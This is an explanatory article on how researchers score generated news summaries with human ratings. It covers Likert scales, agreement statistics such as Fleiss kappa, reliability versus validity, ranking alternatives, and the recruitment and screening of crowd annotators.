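# Human evaluation of generated text with Likert scales and Fleiss kappa, and why agreement is low for summarisation

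## How people are asked to score generated text

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a program has written and judge how good it is. The program may translate, answer questions, write stories or summarise news articles, which is the main case here. Raters often give Likert ratings, which are scores on a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Researchers collect ratings of each text from several people, average them, and compare the averages of competing programs. Many also report how far the raters agreed, using a statistic such as Fleiss kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement is often low for summaries, and whether the averages are still useful depends on how the researchers obtained the ratings and what they want to conclude from them.

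### Why ask people

An article has no single correct summary, because two good editors who shorten it will keep different facts and choose different words, and a reader may be happy with either version. An easy substitute for an answer key is to compare the new summary with a reference, which is a summary of the same article written by a person. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the most popular score of this kind, which measures how many words and word sequences the two texts share.

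Suppose, for example, that the reference is "The council approved the budget after a long debate". The sentence "The council rejected the budget after a long debate" repeats eight of its nine words but states the opposite decision. "Councillors passed the spending plan following hours of argument" is correct but repeats only the word "the".

In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 100 news articles with eleven human-written summaries each and scored every summary against the others for the same article. The average for one common version of ROUGE was under 29 out of 100, even though people wrote all the summaries. They also ranked summarisation systems by ROUGE using a single reference summary per article, and the rankings agreed only weakly to moderately when they used different references. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 automatic scores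 with human ratings on seven datasets and found weak or negative correlations for the scores that count shared words.

Poor references are part of the problem. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how ROUGE and human relevance ratings ranked a set of systems, using a rank correlation that reaches 1 when two orders are identical. On one news dataset, the correlation was 0.26 with the dataset's own references and 0.71 with references written by a large language model. Better references clearly help, but Xu and colleagues needed existing human ratings of the summaries to show this.

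### News summarisation and its two standard datasets

News summarisation means writing a short text that gives the main points of a news article. Much of the research uses two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati et al., 2016) adapted CNN/DailyMail from a question-answering dataset. It pairs about 312,000 articles from the two news sites with their bullet-point highlights. An article averages 766 words and its highlights 53. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs 226,711 BBC articles with the one-sentence introductions that appeared above them, each about 23 words long.

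Those highlights and introductions make flawed reference summaries because nobody wrote them for that purpose. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge them alongside machine-written summaries. The annotators found 37% of the XSum references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Scoring by similarity to such references also rewards some of their errors, which is another reason to ask people to judge summaries.

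### A typical study from start to finish

Suppose a research group wants to know whether the summariser it has built beats three existing ones. The group draws 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set, which is not used for training. Each of the four systems summarises every article, which gives 400 summaries. In this field, a *system* is a model or method under comparison, and an *item* is one output to score, here one summary.

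Three annotators then read every article with its summaries. They do not know which system wrote which summary, and the order changes from one annotator to the next. For each item they give a score from 1 to 5 on several *criteria*, the qualities that the researchers want to measure. Many studies take their criteria from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, who used four:

- Coherence: the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole.
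- Consistency: the summary contains only statements that the article supports. Other researchers call this faithfulness or factuality.
- Fluency: the individual sentences are grammatical and easy to read.
- Relevance: the summary contains the important content of the article and leaves out the rest.

The qualities that people are asked to score vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues dropped fluency because nearly all the summaries in their study were fluent, and they asked for a yes or no judgement on faithfulness.

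With four criteria, the invented study produces 400 × 3 × 4 = 4,800 ratings, which is modest compared with the study by Fabbri and colleagues. They used summaries of 100 articles by 16 systems, with eight annotators per summary (five crowd workers and three experts), which gave them 12,800 sets of four scores.

Researchers then average the scores. If the three annotators give one summary 3, 4 and 5 for coherence, its *item-level score* for coherence is 4. The average of a system's 100 item-level scores is its *system-level score*, which for coherence might be 4.1 for the new system and 3.9 for its best rival. Averaging treats the distance from 3 to 4 as equal to the distance from 4 to 5, which the scale does not guarantee.

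Two further numbers usually accompany such a result, or should. One measures agreement, most simply as *raw percentage agreement*, which is how often two annotators who scored the same item gave it exactly the same score. Three annotators form three pairs, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 count as one match in three. This figure is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. If two people ignore the summaries and each randomly gives a 5 nine times in ten and a 4 otherwise, they will still match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Fleiss kappa and related measures correct for chance agreement, which can change the result greatly. In *Social Story Frames* (2025), two raters scored short summaries of what online communities are for. Their raw agreement on relevance was 90%, but two versions of kappa for the same ratings were 0.85 and 0.00.

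The other number comes from a significance test and estimates how often a gap of 0.2 or more would occur by chance if the new system and its rival were equally good. If such a gap would be rare, the group writes that its system produces more coherent summaries.

### Agreeing, repeating and being right

That final claim depends on the reliability and validity of the ratings. Ratings are *reliable* if researchers would get the same result by repeating the study with other annotators or other articles. They are *valid* if they measure the quality that the criterion names. Agreement between annotators is only partial evidence of reliability, and it cannot establish validity.

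Two invented studies illustrate the difference. In each, annotators A, B and C score two systems' summaries of the same four articles, and each cell lists their scores in that order. In the faithfulness study, every summary by system P misstates a figure from the article, while system Q makes no mistakes. In the coherence study, system R writes better-organised summaries than the other system.

| Study and system | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | System-level score |
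|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, P | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |
| Faithfulness, Q | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| Coherence, R | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3.67 |
| Coherence, S | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.58 |

In the faithfulness study, raw agreement was 100%, but the annotators preferred the wrong system, P, because they liked its smooth prose and did not check its figures. Repeating the study with three more people who read the same way would give the same result, so it is reliable but invalid.

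In the coherence study, no two annotators ever gave a summary the same score, so raw agreement is zero. Yet each annotator scored R higher than S on average, with A giving them 2.50 and 1.25, B 3.75 and 2.50, and C 4.75 and 4.00. The annotators differ mainly in how generously they score. On article 3 they also disagree about which summary is better, since C prefers the one by S, so their scores don't give a trustworthy verdict on that article. The ranking of the systems holds despite these differences partly because every annotator scored both systems. If A had scored only R and C only S, S would have won by 4.00 to 2.50.

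Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Fleiss kappa and also has a maximum of 1. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, before a second round in which the experts reviewed their largest differences. Choosing raters by agreement alone would have favoured the crowd, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to zero.

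Individual summaries give a better idea of which group was wrong than the near-zero correlation does. One summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, was accurate but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency, marking it down for factual errors that the experts did not find, and 2.8 for fluency, largely missing the repeated word. They also tended to give similar scores on all four criteria, as though they were scoring each one from an overall impression. People who share a vague impression can agree fairly well without measuring coherence or consistency.

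Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues in which inconsistent annotation left the ranking of whole systems largely intact, while the ranking of individual summaries was unstable. Low agreement may therefore be tolerable when ratings are used to compare systems but a problem when they are used to compare individual summaries.

### Human scoring in 2025 and 2026

The basic design has changed little, even though the systems have. The largest recent example for summaries is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared human-written summaries with those of five large language models from that spring. Its 1,820 samples came from five datasets covering novels, science, news, video presentations and European law. Three crowd annotators saw each source with six summaries in random order, scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria,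 and then ranked them, which produced roughly 131,000 ratings. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but summaries from two of the models scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

Liu and colleagues report alphas between 0.70 and 0.84, which is high for this kind of work, but they screened their annotators heavily. Of 787 people who took the entrance test, 167 passed by giving scores that correlated with an expert's on 20 trial samples. The researchers later removed anyone whose scores drifted too far from the other annotators'. This screening is defensible, since careless raters add noise, but it means the alphas measure agreement within a group selected for agreeing. The entrance test also relied on one expert per dataset, so if that expert had an odd idea of coherence,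 the annotators would have shared it.

Most studies are far smaller, and human scoring often supplements automatic results. In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026), 12 hired annotators rated 20 medical summaries to supplement scores from a language model. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) come close to the typical study above in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*. They used 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, five summaries of each, and three workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with ratings from 1 to 5 for informativeness, factuality and fluency. Their best system averaged 4.63 over the three criteria, the baseline 4.56 and the reference summaries 3.92.

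A gap of 0.07 is meaningful only if the ratings are reliable, and the agreement figure of 0.703 that Soetedjo and colleagues give is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. They had the workers rank the five summaries as well as rate them, calculated a rank correlation for each pair of workers, and averaged only the highest of the three correlations for each article. If the three pairs on some article had correlated at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, that article would have entered the average as 0.7, although the mean of the three is 0.33. The figure also measures agreement on the rankings, so it does not show how well the workers agreed on the 1-to-5 ratings. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a review of 133 papers on dialogue summarisation, found that researchers regard human evaluation as the gold standard but frequently give too little detail about agreement and the instructions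 to annotators.

Researchers also use this format for text other than summaries. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write in languages with few written resources, such as Acehnese and Hitu. For each of six languages, two native speakers independently rated 810 texts for fluency from 1 to 5, in different random orders. Judging whether the sentences sounded natural required a speaker of the language, since a dictionary check could show only whether the words belonged to it.

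Human ratings are also used to choose automatic scores, so their quality matters even in studies that collect none. Xu and colleagues compared 19 small language models on 2,000 news articles using only automatic scores. They chose their main score because it had matched existing human ratings best, including those from *SummEval*. Any fault in those ratings could therefore have affected the choice of score for all 2,000 articles.

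## What a number on a small Likert scale means

The Likert scale is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert. In *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932), he measured people's attitudes by showing them many statements about one subject, asking how strongly they approved or disapproved of each, and adding up the answers. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale is the whole set of questions, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). Researchers who evaluate generated text usually ask a single question per criterion, such as "How coherent is this summary, from 1 to 5?", and call that a Likert scale too.

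A researcher who wanted to measure coherence in Likert's way might write six statements, such as "Each sentence follows from the one before" and "I had to reread parts to see how they connect", with the second scored in reverse. Each annotator would rate their agreement with all six from 1 to 5, giving a summary a total from 6 to 30. Misreading one statement would shift the total only a little, and if half the statements were scored in reverse, an annotator who ticked "agree" throughout would end up near the middle. The researcher could also check whether answers to the six statements correlate, and drop a statement that doesn't correlate with the others.

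Adding up the answers to six statements about the same quality can make the result much more reliable. If the answers to any two statements correlate at r = 0.4, the standard formula for the reliability of a total of k answers, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 for all six, compared with 0.4 for one alone. Averaging over several annotators also reduces random error, but they all read the same question, so a confusing word in it can affect every score. Adding up the scores for coherence, fluency and relevance is no substitute, because those scores measure different qualities.

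### Choosing the points and the labels

A researcher who uses one question has to decide how many points to offer. Five is the most common choice in text generation, according to the surveys that Howcroft and Rieser cite in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (2021), though scales with three, four, six or seven points are also common. Adding points lets annotators record smaller differences that they notice, but it also makes them draw distinctions that they may not be able to repeat.

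In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how consistently people rate the same item on a nine-point scale. Crowd workers rated how positive or negative English words and short phrases were, and 180 of the terms were shown again to the same worker minutes to days later. In 37% of cases the worker gave a different score the second time, and in those cases the two scores differed by 1.27 points on average. Some of the disagreement between two annotators therefore comes from each annotator's own inconsistency.

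An odd number of points creates a midpoint, which can be ambiguous. Asked whether they agree that a summary is coherent, annotators may choose the middle because the summary is average or because they can't decide. Howcroft and Rieser show a six-point fluency scale that avoids this. "Slightly disfluent" and "slightly fluent" are adjacent on the scale, so every annotator has to rate the text as either fluent or disfluent.

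If the points have numbers but no labels, each annotator has to work out what a 2 is worth. Sinanta and colleagues gave their annotators a full rubric for fluency, with a label, a definition and an English example for every point. In condensed form it reads:

| Score | Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very poor | Largely unintelligible, or in another language, or an automated error message | "Yesterday market she because apples the quickly and was." |
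| 2 | Poor | Meaning mostly recoverable, but frequent errors make the text hard to read | "She go market yesterday buy apples for she family." |
| 3 | Fair | Clear meaning, with some grammatical errors or awkward constructions | "She went to market yesterday for buying apples for her family." |
| 4 | Good | Grammatical and easy to understand, with slightly unnatural wording at most | "She went to the market yesterday to buy apples for her family." |
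| 5 | Excellent | Completely natural, like the writing of a proficient native speaker | The same sentence with "fresh apples" and the ending "since they had run out at home" |

Even this careful rubric leaves room for disagreement. The example for 4 contains nothing unnatural, and the example for 5 only adds information. An annotator who follows the definitions would give both sentences a 5, while one who follows the examples would score the longer one higher.

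The lowest score also covers different failures. When the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in good English that it did not know enough Hitu to write a sentence, the reply got a 1, the same score that jumbled Hitu would have got. A low average could therefore mean that a system writes bad Hitu or often writes none.

Researchers must also choose between one overall score and separate criteria. An overall score leaves each annotator to decide how much a factual error matters compared with a clumsy sentence, and they may decide differently. Separate criteria avoid this problem, but averaging their scores gives every criterion the same importance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend also asking annotators for an overall preference, so that the people who read the texts decide how much each criterion matters.

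### One name for many criteria

Separate criteria help only if annotators and readers know what each name means. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers evaluated individual criteria 478 times, under 204 different names. When Howcroft and colleagues grouped these evaluations by what the researchers seemed to have measured, they found 71 distinct criteria.

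Papers often used the same name for different things. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability, resemblance to human writing and the general quality of both form and content, and "coherence" had eight. A fluency score of 4.2 in one paper may therefore measure something entirely different from a 4.2 in another.

Researchers did not define the criterion in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and in 311 they did not report the question that annotators had answered. Howcroft and colleagues often had to guess what had been scored, and their guesses differed. When nine of them independently classified the criteria in a trial set of papers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, and among the five who agreed best it was 0.25. They revised their guidelines after that trial, but the count of 71 is still approximate. Their difficulty supports their complaint, since specialists who spent 25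 to 30 minutes on each paper could not reliably tell what its annotators had scored.

Annotators can face the same difficulty. In 50 of the evaluations, the question mentioned at least two criteria, as in "How grammatical and readable is this text?" A summary with perfect grammar but convoluted sentences might get a 4 from someone who thinks mainly of grammar and a 2 from someone who thinks of readability. Training them to read more carefully would not bring their scores together, because both have read the summary correctly. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for reporting such experiments, takes several of its questions from Howcroft and colleagues' scheme.

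### Order without distance

Even when the question is perfectly clear, Likert ratings are *ordinal* data, which have an order but not necessarily equal steps. Averaging them assumes they are *interval* data, which have equal steps. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey by Amidei and colleagues in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales made this assumption, and only one gave a reason for it.

The assumption can decide which system wins. In this invented example, two systems each summarise ten articles:

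| System | Scores | Usual average | Average if a 5 counts as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | ten 4s | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| U | four 5s and six 3s | 3.8 | 4.2 |

T scores 4 on all ten of these articles, while U scores 3 on six and 5 on four. T therefore ranks higher if all steps on the scale are equal. U ranks higher if readers value the step from 4 to 5 more than 6/4 = 1.5 times as much as the step from 3 to 4, for example twice as much.

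The steps between verbal labels can easily be uneven. *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis* (2024) gives approximate values from psychometric research for words of degree: 0 for "none", 0.4 for "slightly", 0.7 for "somewhat" and 2.0 for "very much". The step from "somewhat" to "very much" is more than four times the step from "slightly" to "somewhat". These words describe intensity, not the quality of a summary, so the values don't carry over to a scale from "poor" to "excellent", but they are a reason not to assume equal steps by default.

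Many statisticians and social scientists average ordinal scores anyway. Labovitz argued that the error is small and is outweighed by the greater power and easier interpretation of interval methods. The textbook *OnlineStatBook* accepts that two averages can in theory come out in the wrong order, but considers this extremely unlikely with real data.

That view is reasonable when one system is clearly better. No spacing of the points can reverse the result if the winner has at least as large a share of 5s as the other system, at least as large a share of scores of 4 or above, and so on down the scale. T and U fail this check because U has more 5s while T has more scores of 4 or above. The check requires only the counts of each score, and it is most useful when the averages are close and one system's scores vary more than the other's.

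Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) compare systems on a similar principle in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. They count one system as better only if it does at least as well under every numerical scoring that respects the order of the human ratings, and they extend this rule to several quality measures at once. They used it to compare human continuations of a text with a language model's continuations under five rules for choosing the next word. The method avoids arbitrary spacings and weights, but it can leave two systems unranked, which is a drawback for a researcher who needs to choose one.

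### Thresholds and ceilings

Howcroft and Rieser instead suppose that annotators sense quality as a continuous quantity, which *thresholds* divide into the points of the scale. An annotator gives a 4 when the sensed quality falls between the third and fourth thresholds. A statistical model estimates the thresholds from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced. It represents the difference between systems as a shift in underlying quality.

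To test the effect of assuming equal steps, they fitted this ordinal model to six existing datasets of human ratings and used the results to simulate new studies comparing two systems. They set the difference between the systems in advance and varied its size, the number of items and the number of ratings per item. They ran 100 simulations for each combination and analysed the ratings with both the ordinal model and a linear model that treats the steps as equal. The ordinal model detected the difference more often in every setting. With 50 items per system, it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

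The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gives the ordinal analysis an advantage it might not have with real annotators. The simulations also concern differences that researchers would miss, and do not show that averages often pick the wrong winner. Still, a method that might halve the annotation work is worth trying on ratings a group has already collected.

Thresholds also explain the *ceiling effect*, in which scores bunch at the top of the scale and good systems become hard to tell apart. Suppose the thresholds are at −2, −1, 0 and 1, and sensed quality varies around each system's mean in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raising a system's mean from 0 to 0.5 lifts its average rating from 3.48 to 3.93. The same increase from 2 to 2.5 lifts the average only from 4.82 to 4.93, because most summaries already had a 5.

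In an extreme case from Sinanta and colleagues, Indonesian texts that models wrote after seeing a few human examples had an average fluency of 4.994 at each of three text lengths. Each average covers 180 ratings, so it corresponds to 179 fives and one four, which leaves almost no room on the scale to show further improvement.

Agreement statistics can also be low when scores vary little. The rank correlation between the two Indonesian annotators was 0.24, compared with 0.77 for Acehnese, where the models wrote much worse and the scores varied more. The Indonesian annotators gave almost everything a 5, so the correlation depended on the few texts that one or both of them had marked down. They were not necessarily less careful than the Acehnese annotators. Fluency scores for news summaries from current language models can have the same problem, and a harder criterion or a finer scale may help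 more than adding annotators.

### When averages misstate preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky ask when an average rating reflects what annotators prefer at all, which is a more basic question than how to space the points. They borrow the concept of *utility* from economics, where it means a number for how good a person finds something. An average rating then estimates the average utility of a system's output, and that estimate can be wrong even if annotators perceive the steps between points as equal.

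Rounding is one reason average ratings can reverse an annotator's preference. An annotator might sense quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and round up to a whole number. If one system's two summaries each seem worth 3.1 to her, she gives both a 4. If another system's summaries seem worth 3.9 and 3.0, she gives them a 4 and a 3. On average, she prefers the second system by 3.45 to 3.10, but her ratings favour the first by 4.0 to 3.5. Rounding shifts an average by less than one point, so it can reverse only close comparisons. Close comparisons are common because most new systems improve only slightly on old ones.

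Differences between annotators are another cause. Strictness need not change the ranking if everyone scores every system, as the earlier coherence example showed. The problem is worse if some annotators use more of the scale than others. Suppose one annotator uses the whole scale and prefers system T by 2 points, while two cautious annotators, who rarely leave 3 and 4, each prefer U by half a point. The average favours T by a third of a point, although two of the three people prefer U. The first annotator may have seen a much larger difference, or she may just like using extreme scores, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings alone.

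Researchers sometimes rescale each annotator's scores to the same mean and spread, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that this does not reliably make the scores comparable. They say annotators must also agree on the best and worst possible outputs and on the score each should get. They suggest giving annotators a correct and an incorrect reference, which is feasible in machine translation but not in story writing. Summarisation lies somewhere between the two, since the article limits what a good summary can contain but doesn't determine which facts or words it uses.

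Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the standard method on stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. Ninety crowd workers each read stories for five prompts and rated them from 1 to 5. The same workers also judged whole systems by estimating the percentage chance that one was a better writer than another. The researchers expected five results: a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one, a preference for the human writers over the smallest model, and no preference between the human writers and the largest model. The estimates matched all five expected results, and the ratings matched two.

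That score makes the ratings look worse than they were. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, with gaps of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.24 points, though only the largest gap was statistically significant. The largest model also received higher ratings than the human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky count this as an error because people in an earlier study could not tell the two apart, which is not quite the same as having no preference. The experiment is decent evidence that ratings are a coarse measure of story quality, but weaker evidence that they reverse people's preferences.

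Studies with several criteria have a further problem, the *halo effect*, in which one impression influences every score. An annotator who enjoys a summary's lively opening may give it a 5 for coherence and relevance without considering either. The crowd workers in *SummEval* seem to have scored this way. Similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect, though, because a capable system may write summaries that are good on every criterion.

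Planting faults in good summaries is a better way to test whether annotators score each criterion separately. Changing one figure should lower a summary's faithfulness score but not its fluency score, while shuffling the sentences should lower coherence most. An annotator whose scores all fall together in both cases is probably reporting how much they liked the text. Asking about one criterion at a time, or giving each criterion to different people, makes a single impression less likely to influence all the scores, but someone then has to read every article again for each criterion.

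### Asking for comparisons instead

Many of these difficulties arise because annotators have to score each text on its own. They can compare texts instead, most simply by ranking several summaries of one article or picking the better of two. An annotator's strictness then no longer matters, since someone who dislikes every summary still has to put one first. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2007 study of machine translation by Callison-Burch and colleagues, in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert scores than when they ranked.

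However, the number of comparisons that ranking requires grows quickly as systems are added. Four systems form six pairs for each article, and 16 systems form 120. Researchers usually collect only some of the pairs and estimate the rest with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assigns each system a strength. The chance that one system beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a system that wins three comparisons in four is three times as strong as its opponent.

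That strength depends on how often a system wins, not by how much. A summariser could win 60 of 100 comparisons with slightly smoother phrasing, lose the other 40 by inventing facts, and still come out ahead. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best summary is any good. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, used rankings until 2016 and then tried scores from 0 to 100. The scores put the systems in nearly the same order and also measured absolute quality, so the organisers adopted them in 2017.

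*Best-worst scaling* gets more information from each comparison. Annotators see four items and choose the best and the worst. If they choose A as best and D as worst, those two choices order five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with their nine-point scale on the same 3,207 words and phrases, collecting about 64,000 responses with each. They split the responses at random into two halves, scored every term separately from each half, and correlated the two rankings. This *split-half reliability* was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many responses. The gap was widest for difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing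 wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale.

These results are strong, but they are for texts of a few words. Kiritchenko and Mohammad counted one best-worst question about four terms as equal to one rating of one term, and did not measure how much harder the question is to answer. Reading four summaries and checking them against an article takes much longer than reading four words. Mohammad and Felipe Bravo-Marquez also used the method on whole tweets in the *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), but a tweet is still much shorter than an article with its summaries.

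Best-worst scaling would nonetheless suit the typical study of four systems and 100 articles. For each criterion, three annotators would answer a total of 300 questions, picking the best and worst summary in each, instead of giving 1,200 ratings, though they would still have to read the same texts. The researchers would learn less about the two middle systems on each article and would not learn whether all four summaries were bad.

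In *magnitude estimation*, scores still represent amounts. The researcher gives a reference text a value, say 100, and asks annotators to score other texts in proportion, so that one they consider twice as good gets 200. In 2018, Novikova and colleagues introduced RankME, a version for generated text, and a competition for systems that turn data into text used it the same year. The scale has no maximum for scores to bunch at, and all annotators start from the same reference.

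Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this only partly corrects for differences in strictness, because a single arbitrary reference fixes one point on each annotator's scale and leaves the rest free. Two people may agree that a summary is better than the reference and still score it 120 and 300. The method also assumes that ratios of quality are meaningful. Annotators can probably say which of two summaries is more coherent, but it is much less clear what they would mean by calling one twice as coherent as the other.

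## Choosing annotators, hiding the systems and randomising the order

The results of both rating and ranking also depend on who the annotators are and how researchers present the summaries. A typical study compares four systems on 100 news articles, and researchers want differences in the scores to come only from the summaries. They therefore need annotators who read carefully, don't know which system wrote each summary, and see every system's summaries under the same conditions.

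### Crowd workers, freelancers and experts

*Crowd workers* do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They are quick to recruit, but researchers know little about them, and most rate only a few items. *Freelancers* from sites such as Upwork usually cost more, but researchers can check their credentials and have the same few people rate everything. *Experts*, such as English teachers for stories or doctors for medical summaries, have relevant training. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues (2021) in which 39% of papers used one to five evaluators. With so few people, one careless annotator can change the result.

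In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) tested whether crowd workers could replace the experts who had judged a summarisation competition. Each system had produced a 100-word summary of ten news articles on each of 44 topics. Gillick and Liu chose eight systems from across the range of expert scores and had two Mechanical Turk workers score every summary from 1 to 10. One of the eight was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers ranked it first, just ahead of the experts' favourite. Both groups gave it the highest score for linguistic quality, so a halo effect probably raised the workers' overall scores for it.

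Two workers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. Gillick and Liu also found that differences between systems accounted for 13% of the variation in the experts' scores but only 5% in the workers' scores, which makes it harder to rank systems from the workers' scores. Lack of expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because the workers read two reference summaries instead of the ten articles. The experts were not perfectly consistent either. The competition included 226 pairs of identical summaries, and the same expert gave both copies the same overall score in only 119 cases.

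Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared crowd workers with three English teachers. They used 200 story prompts, each with a story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early language model that often lost the thread. Three annotators rated each story from 1 to 5. The average scores were:

| Annotators | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
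|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, a separate group for each kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories a week later | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the top row come from running the same task on three different days with new workers each time. On the third day, the workers' average relevance score for human stories was almost the same as the score another group gave GPT-2's stories.

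The teachers separated the two kinds of story most clearly, but besides their training they had the advantage of rating both kinds. Each worker in the top row rated only one kind, so a difference in strictness between groups could hide a difference between stories. Workers who saw both stories side by side reached the same verdict as the teachers, with smaller gaps between the ratings. For a group with little money, showing every annotator all the systems is therefore the obvious first improvement. Experts may also be affordable, since rating 200 stories cost $144 with workers, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with three certified teachers from Upwork, whose ratings led to the same conclusions.

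Untrained readers also tend to notice the wrong things. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker read five texts. Accuracy was 57.9% when the machine texts came from GPT-2 and 49.9%, no better than guessing, when they came from the newer GPT-3. In a sample of 150 GPT-3 responses, about 47% of the reasons workers gave concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content.

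Clark and colleagues also tried three kinds of brief training with 1,170 new workers. Accuracy at guessing who wrote a text rose to 52% with written advice, 55% with three practice texts and explanations, and 53% with three pairs of texts to compare. Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement. They also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, to 50%. These results don't prove that the workers would have rated coherence badly, because guessing who wrote a text is a different task from judging its quality. But they suggest that a few minutes of training changes what people look at more than how well they judge it. The problem is greater with current models, because their summaries rarely contain the surface errors that untrained readers look for.

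### Screening and paying annotators

Mechanical Turk lets researchers restrict a task to workers with a high *approval rate*, the share of their past work that clients accepted. This excludes few workers, since clients seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or more. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a paper on finding good annotators for summaries, also concludes that a simple filter is not enough.

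Location matters more, at least as a proxy for language ability. Workers outside the main English-speaking countries gave the human-written stories an average coherence score of 3.45, well below the other groups. But some workers hide their location, and many people outside those countries read English well, so a short language test is fairer and more direct.

In a *qualification test*, candidates do a few sample items before the study begins. *TuringAdvice* (2020), which compared advice from people and language models, combined such a test with feedback to workers and pay of at least $15 an hour. For summaries, the test could include one with a changed figure and one with its sentences out of order, since both are clear faults that a careful reader should find. Practice items also help. The teachers told Karpinska and colleagues that they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the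 scale, which is more than most crowd workers ever rate.

*Attention checks* are items with a known answer that researchers hide among the real ones, such as a summary of a different article. According to *COMPASS* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues hid one check among 11 questions about stories, and workers did little better on it than random guessing. Researchers should decide in advance what happens to people who fail. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two participants each missed one of three checks, and the researchers kept them because their other answers were coherent. That may have been right, but deciding case by case lets researchers keep or drop people according to the scores they gave.

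Working time is another useful check if researchers measure it properly. Mechanical Turk reported that one worker averaged 360 seconds per story, but Karpinska and colleagues calculated from the gaps between submissions that the true average was 22 seconds. The worker had opened many tasks at once, so their recorded times overlapped. When the researchers removed everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of tasks because workers finished them in less than 25 seconds, often giving every quality a 10. A study that needs three careful ratings per summary may therefore have to pay for five.

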